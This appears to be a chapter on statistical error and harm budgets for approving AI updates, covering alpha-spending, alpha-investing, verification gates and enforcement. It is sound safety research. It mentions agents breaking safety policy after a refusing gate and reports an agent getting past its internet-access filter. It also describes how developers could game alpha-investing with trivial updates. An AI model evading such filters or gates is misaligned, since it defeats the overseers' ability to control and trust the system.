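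A developer who changes the system can also get the wrong figure by relying on old records. Zhao and colleagues used records of 7,200 runs without a gate to predict how often an agent would break a safety policy under a gate that refuses risky commands and lets the agent try again. Treating each refusal as the end of the run gave an estimated harm rate of 24.5%, just under their limit of 25%. Rerunning the blocked runs from saved states raised the estimate to 27.9%, and the rate in live runs under the gate was 28.8%. Anyone relying on the first estimate would have approved the gate, because that estimate left out what the agent did after a refusal.

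### Changing conditions

A figure that was right on the day of the test can become wrong later, even if the developer changes nothing. In hospitals, for example, patients and treatments change, which can invalidate the error budget that Feng, Emerson and Simon designed for medical software. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) allows for such changes but requires a limit on how far conditions can shift from recent ones.

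The method combines several approval strategies, which range from approving every update at once to using none of the models. It begins by giving each strategy equal weight. After each new batch of patient data, it multiplies the weight of strategy j by

e^(−λ × loss of strategy j in that batch)

and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. The loss measures how badly the predictions turned out, and λ controls how fast the method learns. With a λ of 1.6, a strategy whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's in every batch keeps only about 4% of its relative weight after ten batches. The software may also decline to make a prediction, at a fixed cost, and leave the case to a doctor.

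This option makes the guarantee possible. If conditions shift no faster than assumed, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most the loss assigned to declining plus a chosen margin. The method therefore replaces the error budget with a limit on average loss, and it doesn't limit the chance of a wrong approval. The limit on loss can be loose. In Feng's simulations, the loss assigned to declining equalled the original model's loss and the margin was 60% of it, so the guarantee would have allowed an average loss 1.6 times the original model's.

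In the simulations, the best fixed strategy depended on the conditions. Repeated hypothesis tests worked well when the data were stable, but did poorly when conditions shifted just after each approval. A version of the method that combined twelve strategies did about as well as the best fixed strategy, or better, in all four settings.

The results on real data are less striking. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records to predict deaths in hospital. The loss of a model that never changed rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every quarterly update gave an average loss of 0.075, and the new method gave about 0.08. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, repeated hypothesis tests did slightly better than the new method. The extra protection slightly worsened performance in both cases, and neither dataset had the sudden, badly timed shifts that would justify it.

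The method also requires the correct answer soon after each prediction. A hospital knows whether a patient died, but an AI developer may not find out for months that an agent's code contained a security flaw. Until then, the recorded loss is too low.

### How much live testing a harm claim needs

Some figures are wrong simply because the developer has too little evidence for them. Zhao and colleagues prove a minimum for the amount of live testing. Suppose a test may wrongly certify an agent with probability at most α if its harm rate is above a limit q*. The developer also wants an agent with a lower rate q to pass with probability at least 1 − β. If the runs are independent, the average number of runs needed for such an agent is at least

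kl(1 − β, α) / kl(q, q*)

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how hard it is to tell two probabilities apart.

The minimum is about 35,500 runs when the limit is 1 in 10,000, the agent does harm in 1 run in 100,000, α is 0.05 and the agent has a 90% chance of passing. Zhao and colleagues also describe a test that checks the evidence after every run and takes at most about 44,700 runs on average.

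The simple test of 30,000 runs without harm passes this agent 74% of the time and takes about 25,900 runs on average if the developer stops at the first harmful run. The minimum for a 74% chance of passing is about 24,800, so no other design could reduce that average by more than about 4%.

Records can replace some live runs. In the experiment with the refusing gates, rerunning only the blocked runs took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions. But a run restored from a saved state may not behave like a live one, and the proof shows when this makes certification impossible. Suppose 40% of the runs need to be rerun, and restoration could change their harm rate by up to 5 percentage points. The estimate of the overall harm rate could then be off by up to 2 points. If the agent's true harm rate is no more than 2 points below the limit, no number of reruns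 can reliably certify the agent.

### Estimates that depend on an argument

An estimate of the probability of a catastrophe depends on an argument, such as a model of how the catastrophe could happen and how safeguards would prevent it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. If the chance of such a flaw is much greater than the estimate, the estimate is suspect.

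The full probability has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(sound) × P(disaster if sound) + P(flawed) × P(disaster if flawed)

Suppose the probability of disaster is one in a million according to the argument, and the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The total probability of disaster then depends on how likely a disaster would be if the argument were flawed.

| Probability of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total probability of disaster |
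|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |

The flaw dominates the estimate whenever that probability is above 1 in 1,000. It doesn't always dominate, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. But a very small estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high. If the estimate is one in a million, the true probability can be lower by at most one in a million, but it can be higher by almost any amount.

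Ord and colleagues use the risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their argument to the courts and mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake in the reasoning would be vastly larger than that.

The argument is a serious problem for a schedule with very small allotments. Suppose a harm budget allows a one in a million chance of catastrophe over ten years, or about 8 in a billion each month. One safety argument supports the whole schedule and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the monthly hazard is 1 in 100. The flaw alone then adds

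0.001 × (1 − 0.99^120) ≈ 0.0007

to the ten-year risk, which is 700 times the budget. Front-loading or back-loading the schedule moves a few billionths from one month to another, while the possible flaw adds about 10 in a million in the first month alone.

The allotments in an open-ended schedule must shrink towards zero, so they eventually fall below the risk from any fixed chance of a flaw in the safety argument. A permanent harm budget would therefore need safety arguments that keep getting more reliable.

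Error budgets have a milder version of this problem. The method that reuses one test set for many candidates gave the tenth candidate an alpha of 0.00000027. If the scoring program has a one in a thousand chance of containing a bug that passes every candidate, an unsafe candidate passes with a probability of about 0.001, roughly 3,700 times that alpha. The small alpha still limits errors due to chance, but the developer would gain more from checking the program than from running more tests.

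A second argument can help. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But safety arguments that the same company writes about the same system are unlikely to be that independent.

### The use of rough estimates

One reply is that rough figures can still rank options. Suppose one deployment plan has an estimated risk of 1 in 10,000, another has one in a million, and the same possible flaw adds 10 in a million to both. The totals are 110 and 11 in a million, so the second plan is clearly safer. If the estimates were one in a million and one in ten million, the totals would be 11 and 10.1 in a million, too close for the ranking to matter much. The ranking can also be wrong if one plan relies on a newer, less tested argument. A comparison should therefore include each plan's chance of a flaw.

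Another reply is that a budget forces people to disclose their assumptions. An operator who has to enter a number must say where it came from, and critics can then dispute a particular step. The Mars budget exposed enormous disagreement among scientists about whether microbes could grow there. This benefit depends on publishing the assumptions, because a company that reports only its total can hide a weak one in a precise-looking figure.

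Rough estimates are also more useful for a larger budget. With a limit of 1% over ten years and the same 1 in 100 monthly hazard if the safety argument is flawed, a 1.4% chance of a flaw would use up the whole budget. Even that limit is demanding for AI, given the break-in at Hugging Face. But the calculation assumes that nobody discovers the flaw for ten years. If the operator discovers it within a year and stops the system, the permissible chance of a flaw rises to about 9%. An operator who cannot make the estimate more accurate may therefore gain more from finding out sooner that it is wrong.

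## What happens when the budget is used up

When a clinical trial reaches its last look without crossing the boundary, it has used up its alpha and the investigators make no claim for the drug. A developer who has spent an error budget for updates rejects further candidate updates and keeps the version already in use. Using up a harm budget is far more disruptive because the running system adds to the hazard every day, so the operator can stay within the total only by taking the system offline.

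### What has to stop

An operator has to begin withdrawing a system before its harm budget reaches zero. If the system has a hazard of 0.02% a month and its customers need three months to replace it, the operator must start while the budget still allows at least a 0.06% risk of harm.

In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss compares a system that fails at a rate p₁ with a fallback, such as human staff, that fails at a lower rate p_f but costs an extra f per task, where f is measured relative to the cost of one failure. Withdrawing the system for T tasks prevents (p₁ − p_f)T failures and costs fT, so it is worthwhile only if f is below p₁ − p_f.

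In one of his simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20% halfway through 2,000 tasks, while the fallback failed on 1%. A monitor that withdrew the system when it detected the change cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if each fallback task counted as a fifth of a failure, withdrawal raised the total loss from 220 to 229. A regulator who counted only failures would still call the withdrawal a success. If a failure could be a catastrophe, f, the loss from each fallback task, is tiny by comparison and rarely justifies leaving the system on.

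Keeping the old version after an error budget runs out can also be the wrong choice. If someone finds a security flaw in it, the repair is another update and needs its own share of alpha, so a developer should reserve some of the budget for repairs. Going back to an earlier approved version needs no new alpha, because the budget already includes the chance that its approval was a mistake. This is true only if the system still does the same work under the same conditions.

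### How approvals dwindle

An open-ended schedule never completely uses up its budget, but approvals become rarer. Wu and colleagues calculated how quickly this happens for an update with a true gain of 0.10, where each observation favours the update with probability 0.55 and the old version with probability 0.45. The test can use at most 512 observations, and the total budget of 0.05 is split according to the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule.

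| Official test | Alpha | Chance that their test accepts the update | Highest chance with any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No schedule | 0.05 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| 1st | 0.025 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

A better test would help a great deal at the start, but by the fortieth attempt even the best possible test would miss the update 96% of the time. These figures leave out the screening before the official test, and an update of this quality passes that screening only 39% of the time. Its overall chance of acceptance at the tenth official test is therefore under 2%.

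With a fixed number of test cases, approval can become impossible. In deVadoss's audit of 400 cases, a system with a failure rate exactly at the 5% limit passes every case with probability 0.95^400, or about 1.2 in a billion. If each test spends half of the remaining budget, starting from 0.05, the 26th test has an alpha of about 0.7 in a billion. From then on, passing all 400 cases is not enough evidence to approve a system.

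Wu and colleagues prove a more general result for tests with a fixed evidence capacity C, meaning that no test result is more than C times as likely for the real candidate as under the null. The expected number of acceptances over all time is then at most C times the budget, so acceptances must eventually stop. For 512 observations of the kind above, C could be as large as 2⁵¹², so the bound gives no useful estimate of when they stop.

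### A ceiling on accepted improvements

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, by Arsenios Scrivens, gives a more practical limit. It applies to a gate that scores each candidate and accepts any with a score above t. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 for unsafe candidates and Δ for safe ones.

An unsafe candidate then passes with probability δ = Φ(−t), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, as before. This means that t = −Φ⁻¹(δ). A safe candidate passes with probability Φ(Δ − t), which equals

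Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

A standard result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other use of the score passes more safe candidates at the same δ. Suppose the gate makes N decisions and its values of δ may add up to at most B. Raising δ brings less and less extra benefit, so an equal division is best. If every candidate is in fact safe, the largest possible expected number of acceptances is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + Δ)

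For a million decisions with B and Δ both equal to 1, Φ⁻¹(0.000001) is −4.75. Adding 1 gives −3.75, and Φ(−3.75) is about 0.000087, so the gate accepts about 87 of the million safe candidates.

A B of 1 is a very loose budget. If the million candidates were all unsafe, one would pass on average, and the chance that at least one passed would be 63%. With a B of 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.00000001) is −5.61, and the ceiling falls to about two.

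| Number of decisions | Ceiling with B = 1 | Ceiling with B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 2.0 |

Under the stricter budget, a developer who proposes ten thousand times as many good updates gets only about six times as many approved.

The separation between safe and unsafe candidates may also be much smaller than 1. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) measured separations between 0.059 and 0.091 for small neural networks that control a simulated arm, swimmer and runner. With a separation of 0.091 and a B of 1, the ceiling for a million decisions is about 1.6. A gate that ignored the scores and accepted one candidate in a million at random would average 1.

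Scrivens also built eighteen gates for a network that steers a simulated robot past obstacles, and none of them both limited the total risk and kept accepting improvements. One accepted 37% of the unsafe changes and 42% of the safe ones. Another rejected every change after the 42nd step. These results are less informative than they look, because many of the failures follow from leaving the gate's strictness unchanged. A gate with a constant error rate eventually exceeds any budget, however good its classifier is.

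### Gathering more evidence

The ceiling depends on using the same amount of evidence for every decision. If the developer can combine m independent observations of a candidate, the separation grows from Δ to Δ√m. Accepting 90% of safe candidates with a δ of 0.00000001 requires a separation of 5.61 + 1.28, or 6.89. If one observation gives a separation of 1, reaching 6.89 takes 48 observations. The gate could then accept about 900,000 of the million safe candidates instead of two.

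With 100 decisions and the same budget of 0.01, each decision would need about 25 observations. With a million decisions, each needs 48, only about twice as many, because the required evidence grows with the logarithm of 1/alpha. A separation of 0.091 is a much bigger obstacle, because it raises the 48 observations to about 5,700.

The new observations also have to contain new information. Scrivens's classifiers used a network's parameters or features calculated from them, and examining the same parameters twice adds no information, so the developer has to run the candidate and watch what it does. When Scrivens gave three existing safety methods full access to the simulation that defined which controllers were safe, two made no false acceptances. A full check took 0.41 seconds. The same approach could take far longer for an AI agent that works for hours on each task.

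Whether an error budget halts progress depends mainly on whether testing can expand. Automatic tests probably can, at least for a while, but tests that need expert graders or months of observation are much harder to expand.

Scrivens also has a theorem about unlimited numbers of decisions. It shows that a gate of this kind cannot both keep its total risk finite and accept improvements indefinitely if δ falls like 1/nᵖ with p greater than 1, as it does under the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule. If δ falls more slowly, as 1/(n ln² n) does, the best gate can do both. The ceiling for a finite number of decisions, however, applies to every schedule. Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints from March 2026.

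### Replacing the test with a proof

Scrivens's own solution is a gate that proves a change safe. It starts with a controller that avoids every obstacle in a fixed list of scenarios by at least a distance m. The robot's path moves by at most L for each unit of change in the controller's parameters, so any change smaller than m/L moves the path by less than m, and the robot cannot hit an obstacle in those scenarios. The gate only has to measure the size of the change, and it uses none of the error budget because an unsafe change cannot pass.

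In the obstacle experiment, the permitted change was 0.0073. The changes used to test the classifiers were typically about 0.15, so almost none would have qualified. Scrivens made the changes thirty times smaller for the proof-based gate, which then accepted all 500 without an error. Searching for the best controller within the permitted region improved performance by about 3%. To go further, the developer has to check a new controller against all the scenarios and calculate a new region around it.

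A proof of this kind guarantees only what its definition of safety covers. In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens counted a modified model as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. A model could easily meet that standard and still give dangerous advice. In a later test on a model with 7.6 billion parameters, a stricter check of 50 prompts found 20 violations that a simpler check had missed. Scrivens states that this experiment validates the mechanism, not the adequacy of the safety check. He also had to estimate L for both language models, so the claim of zero risk depends on those estimates.

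### Resetting or splitting the budget

A developer who is running out of alpha may want to declare a new budget. Wu and colleagues warn that restarting without a separate argument does not preserve the lifetime guarantee. If a developer uses ten budgets of 0.05 in succession, the chance of at least one wrong approval can reach 40% even when the tests are independent. The developer can honestly announce that the old promise has ended and that a new one covers only later releases, but people who relied on the lifetime promise still lose it.

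Splitting one deployment into several has the same effect and attracts less attention. A company could register its assistant separately for hospitals, banks and schools, and claim a budget of 0.05 for each. DeVadoss proposes that the regulator set one total for the whole firm and let the firm divide it. The union bound holds for any division fixed in advance, so the firm can give the largest share to the product it most wants to certify. If ten products had equal shares of 0.005, each would need 528 tasks without a failure to meet a limit of 1 in 100, compared with about 300 with the full 0.05.

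If each firm has its own budget, the regulator must know which deployments belong to which firm, and a firm can use subsidiaries to conceal this. Even if every firm is honest, their risks add up, so ten firms with budgets of 0.05 each expose the public to a total risk of up to 0.5. A single budget for the industry would solve that problem, but competitors would have to agree on their shares, as countries did with the Mars budget.

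### Earning some of the budget back

Foster and Stine, in *Alpha-Investing* (2008), proposed a rule that adds to the budget whenever a test rejects its null hypothesis, which in a safety gate means whenever a candidate passes. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rule exactly. The remaining budget, called alpha-wealth, starts at W(0) = αη, where α is the target error level and η is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. After test j,

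W(j) = W(j − 1) − αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) if the candidate fails

W(j) = W(j − 1) + ω if the candidate passes

The amount ω added to the wealth after a pass can be at most α, and the wealth may never fall below zero. With an α of 0.05 and an η of 0.95, the developer starts with a wealth of 0.0475. If the first test has an alpha of 0.02, a failure lowers the wealth to 0.027, while a pass raises it to 0.0975.

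The wealth can still run out. At an alpha of 0.02, it grows on average only if more than about 29% of candidates pass. *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) derives general conditions under which the wealth tends to grow or shrink. When the wealth is gone, the developer has to stop testing to keep the guarantee. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives the same advice to users searching a dataset for patterns.

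Alpha-investing does not limit the chance of ever making a wrong approval. It limits a ratio called the marginal false discovery rate:

expected wrong approvals / (expected approvals + η) ≤ α

If every candidate is unsafe, every approval is wrong, and with an η of 0.95 the inequality limits the expected number of wrong approvals to 0.05. The chance of any wrong approval is then also at most 0.05. These limits no longer apply when some candidates are safe. If a developer expects 200 approvals, the inequality allows the expected number of wrong ones to be as high as ten.

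*Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) points out that the ratio doesn't describe any single programme either. Suppose a developer has an even chance of approving 99 safe models or one unsafe model. The expected number of wrong approvals is 0.5 and the expected number of approvals is 50, so the ratio is about 1%. Yet half the time the only model approved is unsafe, so the ordinary false discovery rate, the expected share of approvals that are wrong, is 50%.

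A developer can also exploit the wealth earned by passing tests. Ten trivial updates that are certain to pass, such as spelling corrections in a prompt, would raise the wealth from 0.0475 to 0.5475. The rule would then allow an alpha of 0.35 for the next candidate, which could be a completely new model. The guarantee would still hold, because even if that model is unsafe, the ratio is only about 0.03. A regulator who permits alpha-investing should therefore limit the alpha of each test and award no wealth for trivial updates.

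Xu and Ramdas offer a stronger guarantee with an algorithm called SupLORD. In one version, the chance that the share of wrong approvals ever exceeds 15% is at most 5%, but the limit applies only after the first 30 approvals. They consider this delay unimportant for users who make many discoveries, but 30 releases of an AI model could take years.

### A simulated comparison

deVadoss simulated 24 certifications, with every unacceptable version exactly at the failure limit, to compare three ways of managing a budget of 0.05. These included halving, which gives each test half the alpha of the one before, and resetting, which gives every test the full 0.05.

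| Rule | Sequences with a wrong certification | Acceptable versions certified | Average certifications per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 1% | 21% | 3.6 |
| Resetting | 23% | 94% | 16.0 |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 92% | 15.9 |

Alpha-investing did slightly worse than resetting, certifying fewer acceptable versions and making more mistakes. It has an advantage in situations the simulation did not include. The results imply that an unacceptable version passed a test with the full alpha about 3.6% of the time. At that rate, if all 24 versions had been unacceptable, resetting would have certified at least one about 59% of the time. Alpha-investing would have kept that chance to 5%.

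DeVadoss suggests that regulators may care most about the fraction of certified systems that are unacceptable. That fraction is a reasonable measure for customer-service systems, whose mistakes a company can correct, but a poor one when a single wrong approval could be a disaster, because a hundred safe approvals would not compensate for it.

Halving also makes the later alphas smaller than the stricter guarantee requires. With the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule, the 24th test would have an alpha of about 0.00008 instead of 0.000000003, and the total would still be 0.05.

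### Making approvals cheaper

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, describe a rule called TRUST for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and workflows. It limits the expected share of accepted updates that make performance worse by at least a set tolerance. A test with a given alpha uses less of the budget as approvals accumulate:

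charge for update t = αₜ / (number of earlier approvals + 1)

The charges can total at most q. If q is 0.30 and is divided equally over 30 rounds, each round can be charged 0.01. The first test then has an alpha of 0.01, but after four approvals the same charge allows an alpha of 0.05, subject to a cap.

The proof bounds how much each update can add to the final share of wrong approvals. If update t is accepted but is unacceptably worse, it is one wrong approval in a final list that contains at least the earlier approvals and itself. It therefore adds at most 1/(number of earlier approvals + 1) to the share. An unacceptable update passes with probability at most αₜ, so its expected contribution is at most its charge. The charges total at most q, so the expected share of wrong approvals is also at most q.

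A language model looks at each candidate before its test and recommends how much of the remaining budget to use on it. A bad recommendation can waste the budget but cannot invalidate the guarantee, because each test's alpha is fixed before the test begins.

Gao and colleagues tried the rule on question-answering and programming tasks with two language models, setting q at 0.30 and the tolerance at 10 percentage points. The table shows averages over six combinations of task and model, with five runs of each.

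| Gate | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any update with a higher test score | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| Test each update, with no overall budget | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

They also ran two versions of Wu and colleagues' method, which limits the chance of any wrong acceptance. One never accepted an update, and the other accepted three across all its runs. Each experiment had only 200 validation examples, so this is strong evidence that a strict lifetime budget can stop progress when test data are scarce. It is weaker evidence for the benefit of approvals that use less of the budget, because TRUST also had an easier standard to meet. TRUST only required evidence that a candidate was less than 10 points worse, while Wu and colleagues require an actual improvement.

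That tolerance is a serious weakness for safety. An update that lowers the score by 9 points does not count as a wrong approval, and five of them in a row could lower it by 45. A q of 0.30 also allows nearly a third of accepted updates, on average, to be worse than the tolerance. The observed results were much better, but they are not guaranteed. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing test data, and Gao and colleagues cannot determine the right size of that correction from the data.

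None of these rules can replenish a harm budget, because approving many safe models does not cancel the risk that an earlier system has already imposed on the public.

### Limits that make institutions stop

Software companies use "error budget" to mean the amount of time a service may fail, which differs from the error budgets described so far. A company that promises its service will work 99.9% of the time has a budget of about 43 minutes of failure in 30 days. When the engineers have used up those minutes, they stop releasing new features and work on reliability until the record improves, though urgent repairs usually continue.

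This budget counts failures that have already happened, so nobody has to estimate a small probability. Resetting it each month is also reasonable, because an hour of downtime in March does no lasting damage to the service in April. A release freeze reduces the hazard when new releases cause most of the failures, but it does little about an AI system that is already dangerous.

Radiation limits for astronauts are closer to a harm budget. NASA allows each astronaut a career dose of 600 millisieverts. At half a millisievert a day, an astronaut would reach that limit after 1,200 days in space and could not fly again. Planners must check the expected dose before a flight, because an astronaut halfway to Mars cannot stop being exposed. A lifetime limit is better justified for radiation than for separate dangers that a person survives, because radiation from earlier flights still raises the astronaut's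 risk of cancer. The radiation limit is also easier to enforce than a limit on AI would be, because a dosimeter measures the exposure and the space agency decides who flies.

AI developers have paused work without a risk budget. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past the filter on its internet access. A pause triggered by an incident can respond to dangers nobody thought to include in a budget, but it comes after something has gone wrong.

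A company can also change a commitment it enforces itself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge depended on safeguards rather than a total probability of harm, but a company would face the same pressure to drop a numerical budget, because stopping puts it at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals continue.

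Outside enforcement could come from businesses that AI companies depend on. DeVadoss names app stores, cloud providers, payment companies and insurers, which could refuse to deal with a system without valid certification. A cloud provider could also check that it is running the certified version. He acknowledges that somebody would have to oversee these businesses too. The arrangement also works badly if the AI developer owns the cloud service or the app store.

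The law could make the stop automatic. DeVadoss proposes that each certification state when it expires, which alarms end it early and what will replace the system. An operator who kept running the system after the certification ended would breach a duty set out in its own filing, and a court would not have to decide from scratch what a careful operator should have done. Similarly, an aircraft's airworthiness certificate remains effective only while its owner maintains the aircraft as required. According to deVadoss, the EU's AI Act requires assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards, but sets no error budget or expiry date.

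An outsider could enforce an error budget by checking facts such as how many tests the developer opened and the alpha for each. To enforce a harm budget, a regulator would also need the power to decide whose estimate of the hazard counts, since a company close to its limit would prefer a lower estimate.
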